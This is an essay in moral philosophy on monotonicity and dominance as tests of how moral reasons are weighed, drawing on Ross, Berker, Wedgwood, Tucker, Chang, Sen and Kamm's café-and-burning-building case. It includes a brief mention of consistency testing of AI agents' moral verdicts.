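# Monotonicity and Dominance as Tests of How Moral Reasons Are Weighed

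## What the tests ask

Monotonicity and dominance are two requirements on how moral reasons combine into an overall judgment. Monotonicity requires that when an act gains a reason in its favour, or an existing reason in its favour grows stronger, and nothing else changes, the judgment of the act not become less favourable. Dominance requires that if one option is at least as good as another in every relevant respect and better in at least one, the judgment not favour the other. Anyone can use either requirement to test a person, a moral theory or a computer program without first settling which acts are right.

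### A promise and an accident

Helen has promised to meet a friend for coffee. On the way she finds an injured cyclist at the roadside, and if she stops to help she will miss the meeting. Most people think it is permissible for her to break the promise. W. D. Ross (1930) discussed nearly the same case in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, where he said that someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose is justified in breaking the engagement to prevent a serious accident or to bring relief to its victims.

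Two changes to the case show what monotonicity rules out. In the first, a second cyclist lies hurt nearby, and Helen could help both. This gives her more reason to break the promise, so it would be strange if it made a justified breach wrong. In the second, there is only one cyclist, but the friend will miss the last train home instead of losing half an hour. The breach now does more harm, so it would be strange if it became easier to justify. Monotonicity allows the judgment to stay the same after either change.

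A consideration is any fact that someone puts forward as bearing on the question, before anyone has settled whether or how it counts. The cyclist's bleeding is a consideration, and so is the colour of the cyclist's jacket if somebody mentions it. A reason is a consideration that itself counts for or against an option, which the jacket's colour does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) notes that sorting relevant considerations from irrelevant ones is a central task of moral thinking. A reason's valence is the direction in which it counts. The bleeding counts for stopping, and the promise counts against it. A reason's weight is how much it counts in that direction. Some facts matter without having any weight of their own, as when coercion prevents a promise from being a reason at all.

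The verdict is the overall judgment of an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives illustrative numbers for a case much like Helen's, in which the person on the way to the café sees a child in a burning building. Saving the child has a weight of 100 units, and keeping the promise has 25. On a standard principle, an option is permissible when no alternative is supported by weightier reasons, and it is required when it is the only permissible option. Saving the child is therefore required. Philosophers dispute whether weights have exact values, but monotonicity requires only that they can be ordered from weaker to stronger.

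Judging whether a verdict has moved requires a verdict scale, which is an ordered set of judgments. For breaking the promise, a short scale runs from wrong through merely permissible to required, and a longer one might rate approval from 0 to 100. The scale has to stay the same throughout a comparison. Suppose the rescuer of the child would be severely burned. The burns are a reason against the rescue and lower it from required to optional, but they also make the rescuer more admirable. An investigator who asked about permissibility in the version without burns and about praise in the version with them would seem to find that a reason against the rescue had raised its standing, but the apparent rise would come from the change of question.

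### The weak form and the strict form

Let V be the verdict on an option, let r be a reason for that option, and let "rest" stand for everything else that bears on the verdict. If r′ is at least as strong a reason for the option as r, then monotonicity requires

V(r′, rest) ≥ V(r, rest).

The inequality reverses for a reason against the option. The formula also covers new reasons, if we treat a missing reason as having zero strength.

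This is the weak form of the requirement: the verdict may stay the same, but it never moves the wrong way. The strict form replaces "at least as strong" with "stronger" and ≥ with >, so every gain in a reason's strength must move the verdict in that reason's direction. In the example above, if the friend's loss raises the weight of the promise from 25 to 60, saving the child is still required, because 60 is less than 100. The unchanged verdict satisfies the weak form but violates the strict one. Nobody would call that an error, since most changes in weight leave the verdict in place on a scale with only three positions. The strict form makes sense only on a scale fine enough to reflect those changes.

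Strengthening the reasons for an option does not always change the verdict, even when no option clearly wins. Suppose you can save a child from a burning house only by suffering severe burns. Many people think that both saving the child and standing by are permissible. Now suppose the child is holding a small dog, which the rescue would also save. The reasons for the rescue are stronger, but the rescue is still not required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses this case against the idea that two options are both permissible only when their reasons tie exactly. If the reasons were tied at 5 units, raising one side to 5.001 would break the tie, yet adding the dog does not make the rescue required. Philosophers explain this in different ways, but the judgment that both options remain permissible is compatible with the weak form and incompatible with the strict form applied to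 permissibility.

The closest published formula comes from research on how a computer should score a network of arguments that support and attack one another. In *Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2016) give each argument an initial plausibility and then compute its degree of acceptability from its supporters and attackers. Their condition of Parent Monotony compares two networks in which the same argument has the same initial plausibility. If the argument has all the same supporters in the second network, and perhaps more, with no new attackers, no weaker supporters and no stronger attackers, then it must be at least as acceptable there as in the first. This weak form covers both adding and strengthening supporters. The strict form is split into two conditions. Impact requires that adding a supporter with a positive degree of acceptability raise the argument's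 own degree, and Reinforcement requires that strengthening an existing supporter raise it further. Both make an exception for an argument already at the top of the scale.

The proviso about a positive degree matters because a discredited supporter may not strengthen an argument. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2018) therefore limits part of the weak condition to supporters that are at least neutral. For example, a notorious liar's support for an act need not improve the moral verdict on it.

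The weak form is also very easy to satisfy. In a joke about the Greek sophist Gorgias, Mossakowski and Neuhaus describe a scoring rule that gives every argument a degree of zero, whatever supports or attacks it. The rule satisfies the weak form because its scores never change, so they can't change in the wrong direction. A judge who answers "permissible" to every question will pass every weak test for the same reason.

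A tester has to assume more when adding a reason than when strengthening one already present, though the two look alike in the formula. When the cyclist's injury goes from a broken wrist to a broken leg, only its severity changes, so it is fairly safe to suppose that it still counts for stopping. With a new fact, the tester must first establish whether it counts for or against stopping, and it may change how much the other facts count. If the second cyclist turns out to be a doctor with only a scratch, Helen could help one more person, but the first cyclist probably needs her less, so the "rest" in the formula has changed.

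### Logical monotonicity

Logicians use the word monotonicity differently, for a property of inference. An inference relation is monotonic if any conclusion that follows from a set of premises also follows from every larger set that contains them. In symbols, if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ. Deductive logic has this property. If all humans are mortal and Socrates is human, then Socrates is mortal, and no further information about Socrates can undo the inference.

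Much ordinary reasoning lacks monotonicity. In the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) repeats, someone who knows that birds usually fly infers that a bird called Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that the reasoner may withdraw a conclusion when more information arrives.

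Moral reasoning is defeasible in the same way. If Helen has promised to meet her friend, we may conclude that she ought to go to the café. Once we add the injured cyclist, that conclusion no longer holds, although the promise is as real as before. This violates logical monotonicity but satisfies the requirement on verdicts, because the injury is a reason against going to the café and the verdict on going has moved down.

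So although new facts often overturn moral conclusions, this does not show that moral verdicts need not be monotonic, since we would expect such reversals if verdicts follow the reasons. The failure of logical monotonicity does not support the requirement on verdicts either. Logicians who gave up full monotonicity went on to ask which weaker constraints should replace it, and they still disagree about some of the candidates. We likewise need separate arguments to settle whether verdicts should always move with the reasons.

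### Weighing without proof

The requirement applies most naturally to a kind of argument that the American philosopher Carl Wellman named "conductive" in his 1971 book *Challenge and Response*. A conductive argument draws a conclusion about a particular case from facts about that case, without appealing to other cases or claiming that the facts prove the conclusion. Trudy Govier, in *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, gives the example of advice to a parent: you ought to take your son to the film because you promised, because it is a good film, and because you have nothing better to do this afternoon. Each reason supports the conclusion separately, so the promise still counts if the film turns out to be bad. In the argument about Socrates, by contrast, neither premise supports the conclusion without the other.

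Many conductive arguments include reasons on both sides. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) sets out in full Govier's main example, a case for legalising voluntary euthanasia. The reasons for legalisation are the right of responsible adults to choose, the unbearable pain of patients, the cost to society and the distress of relatives. The reasons against are that people might abuse the law and that a cure might yet be found. The conclusion rests on a judgment that the reasons for legalisation outweigh the reasons against it.

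Wellman rejected attempts to turn such arguments into proofs by supplying a missing premise, and Govier agrees with him. Deducing "you should return the book" from "you promised to return the book" requires a general rule about promises. The rule that people should always keep promises is false. The rule that they should keep them other things being equal doesn't help, because one must already have judged the case to know whether other things are equal. And nobody can write in advance a rule that lists all the circumstances in which promises bind.

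Wellman also held that each new premise adds to the logical force of a conductive argument, which is a strict monotonicity claim about support. However, he offered no formal rules for checking whether the premises support the conclusion, only the advice to think the argument through again. People do change their minds when they rethink an argument, sometimes with good reason, but they bring the same habits of thought to it.

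Nor did he think of weighing as measurement. Wellman compared it to hefting objects in one's hands and warned against the image of a balance scale, which suggests that everybody will read off the same result. Govier agrees that nobody can literally measure the reasons on each side and subtract. *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations* gives an example of what goes wrong when people invent numbers anyway. Suppose an argument has four strong reasons in its favour, with five moderate and five weak reasons against it. Score strong, moderate and weak reasons as 3, 2 and 1, and the argument loses by 12 to 15. Score them as 10, 5 and 2, and it wins by 40 to 35. (The paper prints the two outcomes the other way round, but its point holds: the choice of numbers decides the verdict.)

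A fifth strong reason in favour brings the argument from a loss to a tie at 15 on the first scoring, and increases its lead from 5 points to 15 on the second. Any scoring that gives a strong reason a positive value and adds up the values will move the result in the same direction. Two people who disagree about the verdict, and cannot show which of them is right, can still agree on which way the new reason should move it.

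Possin (2016), in *Conductive Arguments*, contends that conductive arguments are not a usefully distinct type and that some of them are simply inductive. That objection concerns classification and does not affect a test of movement, which requires only several considerations that bear on one verdict and somebody who has to weigh them. It is hard to see how people could make moral decisions without such weighing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning gives two grounds for doubting that any theory will let people deduce what to do in every concrete case. The first is that theories must themselves be tested against people's convictions about cases, and the second is that any theory faithful to the complexity of morality will contain conflicts among its own elements.

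A tester can compare verdicts with one another when there is no agreed answer to check them against. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, take this approach with AI agents and argue that it requires neither a moral standard nor a panel of experts. They use dilemmas in which both courses of action are defensible, raise a single quantity, such as the size of a harm, through five levels, and allow the verdict to change at most once. In Helen's case, one judge might say she should stop for the cyclist from the second level of injury upwards and another only from the fourth, and both would pass. A judge who said she should stop at the second level, walk on at the third and stop again at the fourth would fail, whatever the right threshold is.

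Their measure accepts steady movement in either direction, so a judge who became steadily less willing to have Helen stop as the injuries got worse would also pass. That judge would fail the test in the formula given earlier, but only because the formula includes the premise that a worse injury is a stronger reason to help. Hardly anyone will dispute that premise about an injured cyclist, but people disagree about whether many other considerations count for or against an action.

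## Why an added reason should not count against its own side

The simplest explanation of why an added reason should not count against its own side is that moral judgment is a kind of addition, although monotonicity also holds on many views on which reasons are not added up.

### The additive model

Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, states the additive model like this. Each reason gets a number, which is positive if the reason counts for the option and negative if it counts against, and the size of the number is the reason's weight. The total reason for an option is the sum

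t = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ,

and the right options are the ones with the highest total.

In Helen's case, suppose the injured cyclist counts 30 for stopping, her promise counts 25 against it, and a letter she has to post before noon counts 10 against it. Stopping then scores 30 − 25 − 10 = −5. If walking on scores 0, she should walk on. A second injured cyclist adds 30, which raises the score for stopping to 25, so she should stop. If stopping had already had the higher score, the second cyclist would have increased its lead.

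The result depends on the other numbers staying the same, including the total for walking on. If the second cyclist were lying outside the café, Helen could help him by walking on, so his injury would be a reason for walking on instead.

Theories that agree on little else fit this model. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain adds up the pleasure an act would cause and subtracts the pain. Ross recognised several independent duties, and Berker suggests that he combined them in the same way, since Ross held that the right act is the one whose rightness in some respects most outweighs its wrongness in others. The numbers differ between the two theories, but in both, adding a positive number raises the total.

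### Rules that do not add

Monotonicity requires much less than addition. Berker calls a rule for combining reasons "quasi-additive" if each reason makes a discernible difference of its own, always in that reason's direction. Under the rule r₁³ + r₂, for example, if the first reason has a weight of 2, it contributes 8 when it counts for the act and −8 when it counts against, so the rule distorts the reason's size without changing its direction.

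The rule r₁² + r₂ does not preserve them. A reason against the act with weight 2 enters as −2, and its square is +4, so an objection to the act improves its total. Multiplication fails too. If r₂ is −3, then doubling a favourable r₁ from 2 to 4 lowers the product from −6 to −12. For rules that are smooth enough to differentiate, Berker gives the condition

∂t/∂rᵢ ≥ 0 for every reason i, at all values.

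This is the weak form of monotonicity.

A rule may also fail at a single weight. Berker imagines one that adds the weights as usual but subtracts 500 whenever r₁ is exactly 10, so that strengthening the reason from 9 to 10 ruins the case for the act. Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that other patchwork rules are harmless, such as one that counts certain reasons twice in certain situations. Double counting keeps every reason on its own side, but it can violate monotonicity if the doubling depends on the reason's weight. If a reason of weight 4 counts double and a reason of weight 5 counts once, strengthening the reason from 4 to 5 cuts its contribution from 8 to 5.

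Several familiar kinds of moral rule pass the monotonicity test without being additive, including rules with a threshold. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an innocent person to save two strangers is wrong, but killing one to save a billion people is presumably permissible. On a threshold view, most additional lives don't change the verdict, but at some number it changes from wrong to permissible, and it stays permissible as the number rises further.

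Other rules always put one kind of reason first. The 2014 paper *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* examines rules that sort pros and cons by level of importance without giving them numerical weights. Under one of these rules, the decision-maker cancels each option's pros against its equally important cons, compares what remains at the highest level, and goes down a level only if there is a tie. In the paper's running example, the two options tie on strong considerations, and one wins because it has three weak pros and the other has none. Adding one weak pro to the losing option would not change the result, but adding one strong pro would make it win, however many weak pros its rival had.

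A rule with diminishing returns also passes. Suppose the weight of helping people is the square root of their number, so that helping one person counts 1, helping four counts 2 and helping nine counts 3. The ninth person adds far less than the first, but still adds something. The rule would fail only if, at some point, helping another person lowered the total weight.

### What "counting in favour" means

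Berker objects that squaring and multiplying make it unclear what it means to call something a reason for an act. He compares reasons with forces in physics. We understand what it means for one body to pull another to the left because such a pull makes a definite contribution to the total force in that direction. If pulls could combine in any way, so that an extra pull to the left might speed the body to the right, we would no longer know what "a pull to the left" meant. Similarly, under the squaring rule, a feature we call a reason against an act always makes the act more right, so we seem to have misnamed it.

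Tucker (2022), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, reaches a similar thought through the metaphor of weight. The 45 pounds of a bench-press bar are the force that pushes it down. Applied to reasons, the metaphor contains what Tucker calls a minimal idea, that whatever pushes an act toward permissibility pushes it away from impermissibility. Tucker uses this idea to defend a model of weighing, but it also supports monotonicity. If we add a push toward permissibility and change no other push, the act can't end up further from being permissible. Fogal and Risberg (2023), in *The weight of reasons*, hold that the weight of a reason is how much support it provides. On that view too, it would be strange if adding support for an option left it with less support overall.

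Berker doubts that monotonicity is merely a matter of words, though this may make it look like one. The principle is hard to formulate precisely, which is unusual for something true by definition. And if the meaning of "reason" alone could rule out most ways of combining reasons, it is unclear why it would not rule out all but one. Berker presses this point against particularists, who believe that no finite set of principles captures morality. They deny that there is a formula for combining reasons, so he asks how they could know that the combination is at least quasi-additive.

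Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, denies that adding a reason to one side always strengthens that side. He compares reasons to rats, because two that are supposed to be on the same side may turn on each other. Lechler gives a clearer example than Dancy's own. You are choosing between a bar with live music and one without. You like live music, but you learn that the band is bad, so you lean toward the quiet bar. Then you learn that the band plays folk, which you don't much like. But bad playing bothers you less in folk music, so on balance the news makes you less reluctant to go to the bar with the band.

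Invented numbers can illustrate this. Live music counts 10 for the first bar and bad playing counts 14 against it, for a total of −4. Folk music counts 2 against, but it also reduces the weight of the bad playing from 14 to 7, so the new total is 10 − 7 − 2 = 1. Lechler distinguishes the folk music's direct contribution, which is −2, from its indirect contribution through the bad playing, which is +7. Lechler argues that the negative direct contribution is enough for it to make sense to call the folk music a reason against going, and that Dancy never denied this.

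Whether monotonicity is trivial therefore depends on what we add. If we increase one reason's weight and hold all other weights fixed, it is almost true by definition that the increase does not count against that reason's side. The claim that learning a new *fact* in favor of an act never makes the act look worse is much stronger, because the fact may change what other facts contribute. A tester presents people with facts and cannot observe the weights directly, so in any test the other weights may have changed.

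A truth about reasons also doesn't guarantee that people will weigh them correctly. Cashiers still get totals wrong, even though adding a positive number always increases a sum.

### Wedgwood's argument for adding

In *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, Wedgwood defends the additive model itself, starting from premises about value. His example is a choice between two Italian restaurants. Luna Caprese has slightly better food, and Sole Siciliano is much cheaper.

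Wedgwood assumes that every reason for action rests on a value, a way an act can be good, such as fidelity, fairness or self-interest. He also assumes that goodness is comparative, so a reason for choosing Sole Siciliano is a fact that makes it better than the alternative in some respect. The overall strength of the reasons for an option is then a further value that combines the specific ones.

The argument next assumes that each value has an interval scale. Like the Celsius scale, it has an arbitrary zero and unit, but one difference can be twice as large as another. The argument also assumes that the score of an uncertain prospect is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by probabilities that are the same for every value.

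Wedgwood then adds two principles that economists name after Vilfredo Pareto. The first, Pareto Indifference, is that if every specific value favours two options equally, there is as much reason overall for one as for the other. The second, Pareto Preference, is that if every value favours A at least as strongly as it favours B, and some value favours A more strongly, there is more reason overall for A.

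John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under similar premises about the members of a society, the good of the whole must be a weighted sum of the good of each member. Wedgwood applies the same mathematics to values. Under Pareto Indifference, the overall score depends only on the specific scores. Suppose one option scores 10 for fidelity and 0 for fairness, and another scores 0 and 10. A fair coin toss between them has expected scores of 5 and 5, and its overall score must be halfway between the overall scores of the two options. Only weighted sums, possibly with an added constant that does not affect comparisons, meet this condition for every such mixture. Pareto Preference then requires all the weights to be positive.

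Wedgwood writes the result as the amount of reason against an option A,

Σ αᵢ mᵢ(A),

where mᵢ(A) is how far A falls short of the best available option on value i, and αᵢ is the importance of that value. Suppose Sole Siciliano falls short by 2 on food and Luna Caprese by 8 on price. If the two values are equally important, there is less reason against Sole Siciliano. If the diner cares five times as much about food, the totals are 10 against Sole Siciliano and 8 against Luna Caprese, and the choice reverses. Wedgwood thinks that these weights come from the agent's own practical reason and leaves open whether there is a single correct set. With any positive weights, better food at Luna Caprese strengthens the case for going there.

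One may reject several of the premises. A rule that uses promises only to break ties in lives conflicts with the measurement premises, because under it no amount of promise-keeping could make up for the smallest difference in lives. Attitudes to risk are another problem, because a reasonable person may prefer a certain 100 units of well-being to an even chance of 200 or nothing, though both have the same expected value. Wedgwood responds by measuring how strongly a value favours each outcome and letting that strength grow more slowly than the value itself. If the strength is the square root of the value, the certain 100 scores 10 and the gamble averages about 7.

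The theorem is less useful as an argument for monotonicity, because Pareto Preference already requires that a gain in one respect improve an option that is otherwise no worse, and anyone who doubted that would reject the premise. The theorem shows that people who accept Pareto Preference and the measurement premises must also accept addition. This addition applies to values, not to the facts that people cite as reasons, and Wedgwood uses that distinction to deal with pairs of facts that support less together than apart.

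### Parity and small improvements

Pareto Preference is a strict requirement, but it applies only when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect. When each option is better in some respect, improving one of them may not determine which is better overall, as with the child who was holding a small dog. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses this to argue that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only ways two things can compare.

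In *Parity, Moral Options, and the Weights of Reasons*, Tucker presents the argument with a moral case in which the only way to save five people is to beat up an innocent man, Jerry. Either choice seems permissible, and Chang holds that neither is better. Now suppose that beating up Jerry would save a sixth person too. Saving six is better than saving five, but it still does not seem better than leaving Jerry alone. If saving five and leaving Jerry alone were exactly equal in value, saving six would be better than leaving him alone. So the two original options are not equal, although neither is better.

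Chang concludes that some options are "on a par", a relation that resembles equality but is less precise. A career in philosophy and a career in law may be on a par, in which case an extra $100 a year for the philosopher does not make philosophy the better choice.

The strict form of monotonicity therefore fails even when the question is whether one option is better than another. The sixth life is a further reason for beating up Jerry, but it need not change how the two options compare. The weak form survives because the sixth life does not make the comparison more favorable to leaving Jerry alone. In other cases, a tester can expect an added reason to change the comparison. If you could save five people, or save the same five and a sixth without burdening anyone further, you would have to save all six. A judge who remains indifferent between those options has overlooked something, but it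 is not obvious that a judge who remains undecided about Jerry has.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports objections to parity from linguistic evidence and from standard decision theory. Tucker objects that parity cannot explain why we are often free to choose the worse option. Suppose someone who has already given a good deal to charity can either spend $17,000 on a car or use the money to save about five lives. Both choices are permissible, but they are not on a par, because saving five lives is far better than having a car.

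### Two kinds of weight and more than one scale

Tucker explains the car case with a distinction that Josh Gert drew between two kinds of weight. Justifying weight measures a reason's power to make an act permissible. Requiring weight measures its power to turn a permissible act into a required one, which it does by making the alternatives wrong. When there are two options, one is permissible if the justifying weight for it is at least as great as the requiring weight for the other. Tucker illustrates this with these numbers.

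| Reason | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits of the car | 300 | 0 |
| Saving five lives | 500 | 250 |
| Respecting Jerry's right | 400 | 400 |

Buying the car instead of saving five lives is permissible, because 300 is more than 250. Beating up Jerry to save five lives is permissible, because 500 is more than 400. Beating him up to get the car is wrong, because 300 is less than 400.

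The same numbers explain, without appeal to parity, why small improvements often change nothing. Suppose each life adds 100 units of justifying weight and 50 of requiring weight. Beating up Jerry is wrong with up to three lives at stake, and permissible but not required with four to eight. At nine, it becomes required, because the requiring weight for saving them reaches 450, which exceeds the 400 for leaving Jerry alone. Most added lives don't change the verdict, and both changes that do occur favor saving people. Readers who think beating up Jerry could never be a duty will want different numbers, but as long as the weights only grow as lives are added, the verdict will never shift against saving them.

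The distinction also makes sense of the case in which a rescuer's burns make the rescue optional and more admirable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's version, saving the child has 100 units each of justifying and requiring weight, while avoiding severe burns has 500 units of justifying weight but only 5 of requiring weight. Suppose the rescuer would instead break two fingers, and avoiding that has a justifying weight of 50. Standing by is then wrong and the rescue is required, because 50 is less than 100. With the burns, standing by is permissible because 500 is more than 100, and the rescue is still permissible because 100 is more than 5. The worse injury has moved the rescue down one place on the scale from wrong to required, from required to optional.

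The weights do not yet explain admiration. One proposal in the entry, from Daniel Muñoz, ranks options as morally better or worse by their requiring weight alone. The rescue then ranks above standing by, 100 to 5, which explains how it can be the better act without being a duty. But higher costs do not widen this gap, since any requiring weight they have goes to standing by. Our greater admiration for the burned rescuer presumably comes from something else, such as her willingness to bear the cost. Raising the cost can thus lower the rescue on one scale, leave its moral ranking about the same, and increase our admiration for it.

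Berker criticises the distinction between the two kinds of weight in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*. He argues that nobody can define a reason's weight by the overall status toward which it pushes an act, and that the proposed rules for combining the two weights lead to wildly implausible verdicts. If he is right, the explanation of the burns fails, and so does Tucker's version of the argument from the meaning of "weight", which relies on such definitions. Berker's earlier argument about what it is to count in favour does not rely on them. People can still judge that the burns make the rescue optional and more admirable, whatever the explanation is.

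Ordinary moral words don't always show which verdict scale a person is using, and "ought" is often ambiguous. In one sense, you ought to do only what you are required to do. In another, you ought to do the best of the things you may do, so perhaps you ought to send your mother flowers on her birthday even though you are only required to send a card. Suppose two people are asked whether the rescuer ought to enter the burning house. Someone using the first sense may say yes if the rescuer would break two fingers but no if the rescuer would be severely burned, while someone using the second may say yes in both cases.

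## Dominance between options and between decided cases

Dominance follows from monotonicity given a few assumptions, because we can turn the worse of two options into the better one by improving it in one respect at a time.

### From one improvement to many

Suppose Helen can get the injured cyclist to a doctor in two ways. If she flags down a car, the cyclist will see a doctor in 30 minutes and her friend will wait 60 minutes at the café. If she calls an ambulance, the cyclist will see a doctor in 15 minutes and her friend will wait 20. By monotonicity, the verdict on the car does not become less favourable if the time to treatment is cut from 30 minutes to 15, or if the friend's wait is then cut from 60 minutes to 20. These two changes make the car's outcomes the same as the ambulance's, so the verdict on the ambulance is at least as favourable as the verdict on the car.

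In general, let option B stand at (b₁, b₂, …, bₙ) on n respects and option A at (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), with A at least as good as B on each. The chain

(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ) → (a₁, b₂, …, bₙ) → (a₁, a₂, b₃, …, bₙ) → … → (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

changes one respect at each arrow. The verdict never falls along the way, so V(A) ≥ V(B). This is a weak conclusion. To show that A is better than B, we need at least one step at which the verdict rises.

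The list of respects has to be complete. If the cyclist could not pay for an ambulance and so begged Helen not to call one, calling one is worse in a respect that the list omits.

The intermediate cases in the chain have to be possible, or there is no verdict on them to compare. If Helen stays until the doctor sees the cyclist, her friend cannot wait only 20 minutes while the cyclist waits 30, so a chain that shortened the friend's wait first would include an impossible case. The chain above avoids this, since Helen might stay after the treatment to talk to the police. One possible chain is enough for the proof, but some respects depend on each other so closely that no possible chain exists.

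A respect that counted in the option's favour at the start must also count in its favour after the other respects have changed, because each step alters the setting for the next.

The proof also assumes that the verdict on an option does not depend on what else is available. As the chain replaces the car with better and better options, it changes what Helen could do instead of each of them, so we can compare the verdicts only if this assumption holds.

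### Unanimous preferences and rights

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen described a conflict between unanimous preference and individual rights. His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and three possible outcomes: a prudish man reads it, a lewd man reads it, or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

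Suppose each man has the right to decide what he reads. Then it is better for nobody to read the book than for the prude to read it, because the prude prefers that. It is better for the lewd man to read it than for nobody to, because the lewd man prefers that. And it is better for the prude to read it than for the lewd man to, because both men prefer that. These three judgments form a circle, so each outcome is worse than one of the others.

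The unanimous judgment applies dominance by comparing the outcomes in two respects, the prude's preference and the lewd man's. A defender of dominance can reply that this list is incomplete. Both men get their wish about their own reading if the lewd man reads the book, and neither does if the prude reads it. If that matters in its own right, neither outcome dominates the other. Sen concluded that unanimous preference should not always settle what is better, particularly when people's preferences concern one another's private lives. Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people can waive their rights over such private matters. The prude would waive his right not to read the book because he can foresee that the lewd man will read it if he doesn't, and the unanimous preference would then prevail.

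If we may add a respect to the list whenever dominance gives an unwelcome answer, no verdict can count against dominance. A tester therefore has to settle the list before seeing the verdicts.

### Levelling down

Equality raises another problem for the list. Suppose a sighted person has a well-being of 10 and a blind person has 5. Blinding the sighted person would leave both at 5, harming one and helping neither. If the respects are how well each person fares, not blinding the person dominates. But someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to grant that the blinding would make the outcome better in one respect. Many philosophers find this concession absurd, and Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection.

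The objection depends on the principle that one outcome cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Larry Temkin calls this principle the Slogan and rejects it. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child with a painful illness but a life worth living, or wait two months and have a different, healthy child. The outcome seems worse if she does not wait, but it is worse for nobody, because the sick child would not otherwise have existed. One can answer this by restricting the Slogan to outcomes that contain the same people, as the two outcomes in the blinding case do. That restriction does not answer Temkin's other main example. It seems worse in one respect if a mass murderer flourishes than if he fares badly, although his flourishing is better for him and may be worse for nobody.

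If Temkin is right, equality can be a respect of its own, and the chain from one outcome to the other breaks. If both people start at 5, raising the first to 10 also makes the distribution unequal, since two people at 10 and 5 cannot be equal. Dominance then implies nothing about the blinding. Egalitarians can still condemn it, and nearly all do, but they have to weigh the loss of sight against the gain in equality.

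### Saving one child when you could save two

In Joe Horton's All or Nothing Problem, two children are about to die, and you can save one or both by sacrificing your arms. It seems permissible to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so great. It also seems wrong to save only one, because you could save the other without any further sacrifice. Horton pointed out that these two claims appear to imply that if you are not going to save both children, you ought to save neither.

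Parfit (1996) discussed a similar case in which the same great sacrifice would let you save either one of a stranger's arms or both. Saving one arm would be admirable if that were all you could do. Parfit thought that if you could save both, saving only one might still be heroic but would be perverse.

Saving both children dominates saving one, and the usual verdicts are consistent with that. It seems odd, though, that saving one is permissible when the only alternative is to save neither, but wrong when you could also save both. The distinction between justifying and requiring weight can explain the change. Suppose the cost is severe burns, avoiding them has a justifying weight of 500 as before, and each child has 100 units of each kind of weight. You may save neither child, because 500 is more than the 200 units that require you to save both. But you suffer the burns whether you save one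 or both, so the justifying weight for leaving the second child behind is 0, which is less than the 100 units that require you to save that child. Adding the option of saving both therefore adds a reason against saving only one, and the verdict on saving one moves in the direction of that reason, as monotonicity requires.

Philosophers still disagree about whether saving one child remains *better* than saving neither. On the most common view it does, even though it is now wrong. Tucker, in *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, holds that the ranking reverses, because a permissible act is always better than an impermissible alternative. He argues that any other ranking would amount to saying "don't do it, but I recommend it", and morality could not then guide action coherently. Tucker explains the reversal with a third kind of weight, which he calls commending weight.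 It makes jumping on a grenade to save others better than staying safe when both are permissible. Saving a child has more commending weight than avoiding burns, but on Tucker's view commending weight ranks two acts only if both are permissible or both are wrong.

This ranking seems harsh on the child whom a half-hearted rescuer could still save. Theron Pummer's *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) argues that saving only one child is wrong, but that on the assumption that you won't save both, you may save one or none. Tucker's ranking gives a similar answer if we treat saving both as ruled out, because saving one is then permissible and its greater commending weight puts it first. Horton's own solution, which Tucker disagrees with, is stricter because it doesn't permit you to save neither child if you are willing to make the sacrifice to save one.

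If a tester adds an option to a case and the verdict becomes less favorable, the tester should therefore not count the change as an error. The wording of the question also matters, because "May you save only one?" and "If you won't save both, may you save one?" can have different correct answers.

### The café and the burning building

Frances Kamm described a case in which you have promised to meet a friend at a café and, on the way, you pass a child in a burning building. You can keep the promise, you can save the child and be severely burned, or you can stand around and watch.

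The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weighing reasons illustrates the puzzle with the same weights as before: 100 for saving the child, 25 for keeping the promise, and 500 for standing by, which avoids the burns. The weight of 500 explains why you may stand by if your only alternative is to save the child. But standing by is wrong when you could keep your promise instead, so a reason with a weight of 25 seems to outweigh one with a weight of 500.

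According to the entry, the 500 units are for avoiding the burns, and you avoid them at the café too. Standing by therefore has a weight of 500 against saving the child but 0 against keeping the promise. Philosophers call a reason contrastive when its weight varies with the alternative. Dominance gives the right verdict without any numbers, because going to the café is no worse than standing by for you or for the child, and it keeps the promise.

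To get all three verdicts right, the 500 units for avoiding the burns must not count when we compare going to the café with standing by, since you avoid the burns either way. Suppose we do without contrastive reasons and count the 500 units in favor of both. The café then scores 525 and standing by scores 500, so the café wins. But with a single kind of weight, it would be wrong to save the child, which scores only 100, and nobody believes that. If we make the 500 units purely justifying, with no requiring weight, saving the child becomes permissible again, but so does standing by, because 500 is far more than the 25 units with which the promise requires you to go to the café.

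*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule that has this effect, called ground independence. The rule compares two options by counting only the facts that support one but not the other. Applied to Kamm's case, it gives these results.

| Comparison | Justifying weight for the first option | Requiring weight for the second | Is the first permissible against the second? |
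|---|---|---|---|
| Standing by against the café | 0 | 25 | No |
| Standing by against saving the child | 500 | 100 | Yes |
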